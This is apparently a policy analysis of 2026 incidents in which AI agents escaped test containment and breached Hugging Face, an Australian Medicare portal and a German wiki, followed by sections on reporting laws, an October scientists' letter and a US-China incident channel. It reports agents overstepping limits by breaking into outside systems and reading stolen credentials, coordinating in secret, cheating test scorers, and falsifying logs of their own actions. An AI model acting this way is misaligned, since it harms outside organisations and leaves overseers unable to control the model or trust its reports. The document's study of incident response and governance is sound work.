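### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a network that it had tried to cut off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, after OpenAI let them examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), puts the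 number of agents that took part at about 700.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

- **About 26 May:** An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages on an internal software server and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that it can continue.
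- **5 July:** After another alert, staff find that agents have taken over the software server. They take it offline and tighten its settings. The tests resume on 7 July.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **By 16 July:** Hugging Face detects the intrusion, removes it, reports it to law enforcement and announces it publicly.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data.
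- **19 July:** OpenAI receives a third alert and starts to stop the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI makes this public.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports.

Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own, using monitoring software that uses AI to sort security alerts. It then took the usual steps: it closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen passwords and advised users to change theirs. It could do all of this without knowing whose agents they were. The attack fell mostly on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day, so its first reaction was probably slower than it would have liked.

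Police officers were probably the first officials to hear about the attack, although Hugging Face did not say in which country. They would have received a report about an unknown AI system. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions contacts with Hugging Face, outside security advisers and other affected companies, but not with any government. Governments may therefore have learned from OpenAI's public statement on 21 July whose agents these were.

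The two companies matched the missing agents to the break-in partly by luck. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had left on another company's service and asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

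An international desk of the kind Truby proposes would not have made the match any faster if it had relied on OpenAI to report the attack itself, because the company did not know about it until 20 July. The desk might have been faster if OpenAI had also reported the events of 5 July, because it would have had a record of agents taking over a server at OpenAI when Hugging Face announced, 11 days later, that an unidentified AI agent had broken into its systems.

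### Who could stop the agents

As far as the published accounts show, every order to stop the agents came from inside the two companies. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours agents gained control of more of OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored passwords and keys.

Shutting down the models behind the agents took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work involving the internal model family, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. On 29 July, nine days after OpenAI realised what had happened, staff found another version from the same family still running, although the models ran only on the company's own servers. A government that ordered a developer to switch off a model would need to ask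 for proof that it had been switched off.

The more harmful delay came before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the problem as a failure to notice or act on several warning signs. On 27 June the responders correctly traced the activity to a hacking test, which may have reassured them because such tests are expected to produce suspicious traffic. On 5 July they reacted more strongly, but the incident managers still did not understand that the agents were cooperating or why that mattered.

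OpenAI handled the software flaw much better. It told JFrog, which makes the server software, on 6 July, one day after finding that the server was compromised. Security engineers have long had customs for reporting such flaws, including whom to write to and what to send. They had no similar custom for reporting that a group of agents had started to work around its controls.

OpenAI now plans to set severity levels that trigger an internal warning, name the teams that must respond and decide who can pause a model. This would answer several of the six questions for one company. The plan also covers telling affected parties "where appropriate", but does not mention governments.

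Safeguards on closed models blocked Hugging Face's analysis, an obstacle that a government could help remove in advance. Using an open-weight model on its own machines, the company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access to its models. A hospital or a small ministry would need such access before an attack, because it may not have the computers to run a large model itself.

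### Australia's Medicare portal

At about four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government statistics portal and retrieved files that were not public. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, operates the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal held spending statistics and that officials did not believe the agent had seen personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

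Nobody in Australia noticed the break-in. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of past test and training runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. Documents later tabled in the Australian parliament show what happened next, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out in order. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message at 2:12 p.m. the next day, during their daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the security hole on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Albanese told the public on 24 September.

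The email arrived 83 days after the break-in, and somebody read it the next day. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in, and at least 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have removed most of the second delay but none of the first. In its public statement about Hugging Face on 28 July, OpenAI had also said it would keep notifying the owners of other services its models had accessed, referring to accounts found in that review (OpenAI, 2026). It took much longer to report the Medicare portal break-in than that promise suggested.

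The message was reasonably useful. OpenAI explained how the model had made the server follow its instructions, listed the kinds of files it had read, admitted that it had created a test file on the server, and offered evidence and a briefing. But the message called the incident a "security vulnerability", the term an outsider might use to report a flaw in a website. It also said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese report that relays another outlet, lists credentials among the data that the model retrieved. If that is right, OpenAI's message was wrong on an urgent point, and the agency's engineers needed a prompt correction.

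Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. Both complaints were fair, though the second also reflects on his own government. Services Australia's security operations centre runs around the clock, and its analysts worked overnight on the case once it reached them, but the company had written to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A list of round-the-clock contact points like the IAEA's could have saved about a day and a half. Australia's AI Safety Institute, a member of the international network of such institutes, was among the last to know.

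The tabled messages also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the break-in before the Australian government was ready. An agreement could settle the timing beforehand, for instance by fixing how many days a victim has to secure its systems before either side goes public.

The Australian government responded through its own agencies, since it could not order OpenAI to do anything about the agent, whose activity had ended by September. Specialists from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, joined a forensic investigation, and a taskforce and a rapid review began work. The investigation also covers why the government's systems failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения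 Medicare* reported that three more government health websites may have been affected, though officials had not confirmed this in September.

The Australian government is preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. Its options include a dedicated AI safety body and criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain offences. Báo Mới notes that lawmakers have yet to settle what would count as negligence and how Australia could enforce the law against a foreign company. Enforcement is the harder problem, because the evidence and the people responsible would probably be in California. A duty to report break-ins would be easier to comply with and to check than a duty to prevent them all.

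### The German wiki and the other developers

OpenAI's agents had misused another outside website before the Medicare portal. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of them used DseWiki, an obscure German-language site for programmers, as a message board for sharing ways to cheat on tests. Four independent researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*.

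The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent posted instructions for finding a backup page. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not said when it learned of the problem. The company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in early September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

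OpenAI replied that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and promised to publish its own framework. The industry does need a standard, but OpenAI could have told the wiki's moderators without one. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, which was a good clue to the source, but the moderators may well have dismissed it because anyone can put a company's name in a username.

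Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during tests in May, and the breaches were public by late September. The Insider counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such a breach in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

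The table counts days from the start of each incident, using Australian dates for Medicare.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Developer told the victim | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days), after the victim had noticed by itself | By 16 July (5 days), when the victim told law enforcement | 16 July (5 days); OpenAI's role on 21 July (10 days) |
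| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | Same email; prime minister's office about 19 September (92 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 11 May | Unknown; perhaps by 2 July (52 days) | Unknown | European Commission by 7 September (119 days) | About 4 September (116 days) |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April at the earliest | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July (3 to 4 months) |
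| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 24 September (less than 5 months) |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 24 September |

The Hugging Face attack became known fastest because the victim noticed and announced it before the developer knew. When victims noticed nothing, disclosure had to wait until the developer searched its own records. A law requiring developers to check their test logs within a few days would probably save more time than a shorter reporting deadline, but it would be expensive, since OpenAI had billions of runs to examine. An automatic search for agents that had reached outside networks might catch the worst cases at a lower cost.

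### Whether the reporting laws were used

Under the EU's code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. If that deadline applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July, eight days before the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack had to be reported but that future ones may not have to be. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in this attack alongside an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If a prototype acted alone in a future attack, its developer could more easily claim the Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market.

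It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face, but it did file one on the German wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, who confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received the report but would not say when. OpenAI may have reported promptly and in confidence, or only after journalists started asking questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline.

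OpenAI did not file a formal report on a further incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies, so OpenAI did not necessarily breach it. Informal contact may be enough when the office already knows what to ask, but it is a poor substitute for a report when the office has not heard of the incident.

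American law does not seem to have required anyone to report these events. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover them. The closest fit is probably California's category for models that deceive their developers. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained small falsifications. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer rather than their developers. The law also covers deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company could easily decide that it did not.

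After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether this proved that reporting should be mandatory, since the EU had received a report. The Commission has not disclosed when it received that report, which weakens the comparison, but the contrast suggests that companies treat a legal duty to report differently from a letter from members of Congress.

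### Who checked the companies' accounts

Nearly everything known about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues worked at its offices for six days, and OpenAI chose the period they could examine. Their work did not cover the company's own investigation, so they did not check whom OpenAI had told or when. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, although they wrote that a note marks any removal important to their conclusions.

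The investigators wrote that they knew a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted the law to require access like that of American air-crash investigators once an incident passes a set level of severity.

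METR itself wants companies to log such incidents and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This is compatible with giving an investigator legal powers, since the investigator would still need logs. An air-crash investigator can retrieve a flight recorder from the wreckage, but after an AI incident the developer holds nearly all the evidence, and a victim like Services Australia might not have known there was anything to investigate.

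### Hacking incident or loss of control?

One reading is that the break-ins were engineering failures, which existing cybersecurity practice can fix. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) takes roughly this view in its title and criticises OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Hugging Face contained the attack with ordinary measures, and OpenAI began stopping its agents within hours of the last alert. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when run with the software and instructions of its public chatbot. On this reading, developers need better-sealed tests, quicker alerts and fewer impossible test questions, and governments need no special plan.

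The other reading is that the break-ins were early cases of loss of control. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many joined the attack even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Regnier spoke of a loss of control over AI agents and said it was not the first. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company itself considered the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. A failure of alignment means that models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

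The published scales differ on how serious the incidents were. The agents hid some of their actions and did measurable harm, which points to Level 4 out of 5 on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. Under the definitions of Stix and colleagues, however, the incidents were only deviations, because the damage was limited and people could contain it. If governments are to use such a scale to trigger a response, officials need to choose one before the next incident.

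The loss-of-control reading seems right for the days from 8 to 19 July, when agents were on the internet and nobody at OpenAI was directing or stopping them. The engineering reading fits what happened next, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers and staff could switch them off. A copy running on rented servers abroad, as in the Finnish example, would have been much harder to stop.

The choice matters most for who receives a warning. After an ordinary break-in, a company can tell the victim and the maker of the faulty software, as OpenAI did in July. If agents are starting to evade their developers' controls, other developers and governments also need to know, because their own systems may be affected next. By the end of May 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reached outside systems without permission, but none of these incidents was made public until July. If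 one developer had confidentially warned the others in the spring, even without naming the model, they would have had a reason to search their logs before the attack on Hugging Face.

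## The October 2026 scientists' letter calling for an international body

On 13 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several hundred scientists published an open letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. They want developers to keep such models off the internet for now and an international body to set containment standards and record failures. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* prints the three recommendations word for word. The recommendations are much narrower than the Venice statement and more precise about containment and records, but they include no contingency plan.

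### Who drafted and signed it

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, said he and others drafted the letter after talking with people in AI and computer security, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026). The article does not name the other drafters. Lie and his colleagues were worried about AI models breaking out during tests.

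Arab48 counted 406 signatories on 14 October, and the Greek technology site InfoCom counted 499 on 19 October. They come from 34 countries, with nearly 70 from Canada. Some are close to government, including Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who lead the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who sits on the Canadian prime minister's new AI advisory council, according to Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*.

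It is unclear whether any Chinese scientists signed. BetaKit, Global News, dpa-AFX and Arab48 name eight signatories between them, all of whom work in Canada, the United States or Australia, but that is weak evidence about a list of 499 people. Chinese participation would matter because one of the models that got past its test restrictions in 2026 came from Moonshot AI in Beijing, and Chinese developers would have less reason to report to a body whose founders were all foreign. Two of the four conveners in Venice were Chinese, and the other two, Bengio and Stuart Russell, also signed the new letter.

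### Keeping models off the internet

The signatories call on organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models to immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems", which limit what a model can reach and do. At first, these organisations should by default "air gap" the models, isolating the computers they run on from the internet and other outside networks.

InfoCom's recommendations cover models able to find and exploit software flaws. This probably includes most of the leading general-purpose models, since versions of Claude and Gemini were among the models that broke into other organisations in 2026. The recommendations don't set a test score or other threshold, so each developer would decide whether its model qualified.

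Air gaps suit hacking tests well, because a developer can copy the vulnerable programs onto a closed network and run the tests there. OpenAI's agents were working on such a test, ExploitGym, when they got out in July. In ExploitGym, agents try to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks.

However, several developers had already meant to isolate their models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which Claude models had broken into real companies because a partner's test environment had stayed online by mistake. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and it reached 15 systems before it was removed. Two of the three companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. Meta's Muse Spark broke into another company after a similar error.

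A rule requiring air gaps would not have prevented these mistakes unless someone had checked the connections. "High-assurance" is therefore the more important demand, because in security engineering it means there is strong evidence that a barrier works. CNA reported that the signatories also want independent oversight of these models and consider voluntary commitments inadequate. Independent inspectors could do this checking, but the three recommendations don't assign anyone to inspect a developer's tests.

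Air gaps are much less practical for models in everyday use. An agent that compares hospital prices, for example, has to read hospital websites. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending, which presumably required some internet access. The signatories seem to accept this, because they describe air-gapping as a measure for "the short term".

InfoCom reports that, for models that stay connected, the signatories want developers to weigh each permission against how unpredictable the model's behaviour is, including the possibility that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A cautious developer might let the medical-spending agent read pages on approved sites but not send commands to their servers. The signatories acknowledge that the right balance is hard to find and will take cooperation between AI researchers and security experts.

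### What the international body would do

The body would standardise ways of letting a model reach beyond its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs, without losing control of it. It would cover alignment (how the model itself behaves) and containment. Companies that accepted air-gapping as the default could have a reason to support the body, because they would need its standards before they could in good conscience connect their most capable models. But nothing obliges them to accept the default, and Arab48 and InfoCom point out that the letter has no legal force.

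The signatories want the body established "in consultation with governments" and with experts in AI and cybersecurity. Like the Venice signatories, they do not specify who would establish, host or pay for it. A government that supported the idea would not know whether to take it to the United Nations, the network of safety institutes or the G7.

The recommendations don't let the proposed body license a model, fine a company or order a shutdown, so BetaKit's headline overstates the proposal by calling the body a regulator. Toby Walsh, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the body's value would lie in sharing information and overseeing incidents. He also said that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

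### The registry

The body would also keep a registry of containment failures. A containment failure is a better trigger than any in the Venice statement, because a developer can usually establish that an agent reached a network it was supposed to stay off. It also doesn't require proof of harm first, which California's law normally does.

The reporting duty is a little narrower, covering "security incidents involving containment failure", and companies could dispute what that includes. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, got around the limits of a sandbox based on the British AI Security Institute's testing framework and copied test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub. Containment clearly failed, but Moonshot could argue that copying answers is cheating rather than a security incident. CNA describes the registry as covering "significant" incidents. That word does not appear in the recommendations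 and would give companies even more room to leave things out.

The recommendations also don't specify who must report. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* interprets them as requiring companies to report. That is the natural reading, since only the developer is likely to know that its containment failed. But outsiders sometimes notice first. On 30 September a San Francisco laboratory that monitors AI activity reported that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. If the registry accepted reports like this, its staff could compare them with developers' reports of missing agents.

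The body would eventually make the reports public, but the signatories do not set a date. Some delay is reasonable, since security researchers commonly give a software maker time to repair a flaw before publishing it. The registry would need a similar fixed period, or companies could argue indefinitely that it was too soon to publish.

The signatories want publication to serve "both learning and accountability purposes", which can conflict. Walsh compares the registry to aircraft accident investigation, from which the whole industry learns. Aviation investigators generally investigate causes separately from blame, partly so that pilots and airlines will speak openly. A company that expects its report to appear in a lawsuit will have its lawyers write it, and other developers will learn less from it. The body could reduce this conflict by publishing the technical causes early and leaving penalties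 to national authorities.

### Beside the Venice statement

| Question | Venice statement (2024) | Scientists' letter (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action? | "Severe" incidents and catastrophic risks, with no definition | A security incident in which containment failed |
| Who tells whom? | Incident reporting should exist; no recipient given | Companies, on the natural reading, tell the international body, which later tells the public |
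| How fast? | No deadlines | Containment at once; no deadline for reports or publication |
| Who may order what? | Experts may have to approve a developer's safety case | Nobody |
| What crosses borders? | Dialogue and mutual recognition of rules | Incident reports and containment standards |
| Funded, rehearsed, enforced? | A call for funding; possible loss of market access | No budget, exercises or penalties |

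The letter improves on the Venice text mainly by sending reports across borders. European and American reporting laws send reports to officials in the jurisdiction that passed the law, whereas under the letter's recommendations they would go directly to an international body. The letter would do little to speed up reporting, because it sets no deadline. OpenAI could have taken as long to tell the new body about the Medicare break-in as it took to tell Australia and still have complied.

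The letter's recommendations also omit the parts of the Venice text on national authorities, model registration, tripwires and contingency plans. They apply only to models that can carry out cyberattacks, so they would not cover a model that helped someone design a biological virus unless the model had also escaped.

In the hospital case, a well-built air gap would have prevented the emergency. If the air gap failed, the recommendations would require the company to report to the international body, but would not require anybody to warn the hospital. The body could help identify the intruder only if the report came quickly and somebody on duty read it.

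Leaving out contingency plans may have been deliberate. Experts in AI and security can agree on sandboxes without deciding which minister may shut down a network, and a short letter is easier to sign. The omission is still a gap, because the signatories predict that without immediate changes these incidents will continue and become "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure.

### Does the AI Act already cover this?

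On 9 October, four days before the scientists published their letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

Her view is partly right, because the EU already has deadlines, fines and an office to receive reports, all of which the letter lacks. But the Act may not cover models that escape during testing, which is the scientists' main concern. Nor could other developers learn from confidential reports to Brussels. Europe might need the proposed body less than other places do, but it would still benefit from knowing about failures that developers report elsewhere.

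### Were these just engineering failures?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI.

The signatories agree with much of the first half of this. They called some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" that better sandboxes and procedures could have prevented, according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Walsh also thinks basic measures, such as disconnecting the test environment and reducing the agents' permissions, would have stopped some of them. The remaining disagreement is about the models' behaviour. The signatories want research into making it more predictable because they don't expect barriers alone to be enough.

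LeCun's argument is a good reason not to treat the break-ins as proof that AI will destroy humanity, but it doesn't count against the recommendations. If these were ordinary engineering failures, better isolation and a shared record of mistakes are the usual remedies. Governments investigate aircraft accidents even though these don't threaten human extinction.

### What governments have offered

The Trump administration opposes binding rules that could slow innovation while American companies compete with China, NDTV reports. It prefers voluntary promises, such as those in the White House accord of September. Its AI task force has also told developers to report security incidents, so American officials may want much of the same information as the scientists but be unwilling to let an international office have it.

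Canada's proposal is closer. In September, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, spoke to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board", though he had only floated the idea. According to BetaKit, the board would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models and would include incident reporting. It would have far more power than the body in the letter, so it may be harder to agree on. The G7 includes the United States, home to most of the developers that reported break-ins, but not China.

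The most relevant step after the letter was the Paris Call of 9 November, but its signatories agreed only to explore whether an international mechanism would help.

### The deadline for red lines

An earlier appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, did set a date when it urged governments in September 2025 to reach an international agreement on red lines "by the end of 2026". Its signatories wanted the lines to be clear, verifiable and in operation by then, with strong enforcement. They also wanted the agreement to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

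The 2025 appeal covers a much wider range of dangers than the 2026 letter, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children. It does not list the red lines, so governments would have to negotiate them, which is a lot to do in 15 months. It would be particularly hard to define a red line on mass unemployment that an inspector could check.

The break-ins of 2026 show why verification matters. Scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 had proposed a red line against AI systems that carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. If governments had adopted it, someone would have had to decide whether the attack on Hugging Face crossed it, and OpenAI held almost all the evidence. A registry of containment failures would provide some of the records such an agreement needs, so governments could usefully set one up before they agree on red lines.

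Governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline. The Paris Call is the closest they have come since the scientists' letter, and neither the United States nor China signed it. The UN's Global Dialogue includes both countries, but it does not negotiate agreements and will not meet again before the deadline.

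## The US-China AI incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Companies in these two countries build most of the world's leading models, so a working channel between them would matter more than one between any other two governments. The public agreement is a few sentences long, and by late November neither government had said publicly what should trigger a message or who would answer it.

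### From Woodside to Washington

The idea predates the Venice statement. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The leaders authorised talks, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American limits on chip exports. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, says in Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) that the Chinese "weren't really interested in negotiating in good faith on shared risks".

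The named witnesses are American, and Chinese diplomats might describe the meeting differently. The United States had just cut off China's access to advanced chips, which gave China some reason to distrust it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a "trap".

In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi still reached one agreement on AI, which was to keep it out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks but found it uninterested.

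In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Trump said on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", but gave no details.

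Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, handled the detailed work. Their teams discussed AI in New York on 20 September during a round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The next day Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism".

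Trump seemed to undercut him on 24 September, the main day of Xi's visit to Washington, by posting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. The proposal probably survived, even though Trump had just ruled out limits, because a telephone line does not restrict what any company may build.

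### Two short texts

On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stated that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's foreign ministry released its own eight-point list the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the American wording, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) gives the Chinese wording. *US-China AI hotline?* (Mint) quotes the ministry's reply about the term "super intelligence".

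| Subject | American text | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergencies | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Neither confirmed nor denied; the ministry "respects" the American wording |

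The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, since both sides know which technology they mean. The word "incident" could cause more trouble, because neither text defines it. The change from Bessent's proposal may also matter. He had asked for a notification mechanism, which suggests that one side tells the other when something happens, but the two governments announced a communication channel, which either could leave unused without breaking the agreement.

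China also presents the arrangement as one part of the global governance of AI. On 28 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

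### What Bessent added in November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard both countries against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between their systems. He also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

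The Azerbaijani news agency Report, which cites the official text, gives the most precise version of his remarks on the channel. According to its *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), the channel will let each country promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

This goes further than the September texts because it specifies who speaks first, about what and roughly how fast. But the channel only allows a warning, and Bessent did not say that either government had promised to give one. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

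### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but the outcome was less definite than that.

The phrase seems to come from Trump's interview with NBC. The Greek edition of HuffPost carries a Reuters account of it in *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails, at least on a minimal basis, was a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. The first-hand source is therefore Trump's recollection of a conversation, and it describes a shared opinion rather than a set of rules.

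He went a little further at a White House press conference the next day, saying "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us" (Ordoñez and Myre, 2026, *The latest from Trump's press conference*). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no announcement of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

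In the Chinese account, which Global Times relays from Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or the incident channel. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* after the meeting. Trump had meanwhile told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

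On 20 November, Bessent also told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing this in the same interview as a rule for "major" military operations. These are different commitments, since an air-defence system that fires by itself might break the first but not the second. No written statement included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work. If the two governments put it in writing, it would extend the Peru agreement beyond nuclear weapons.

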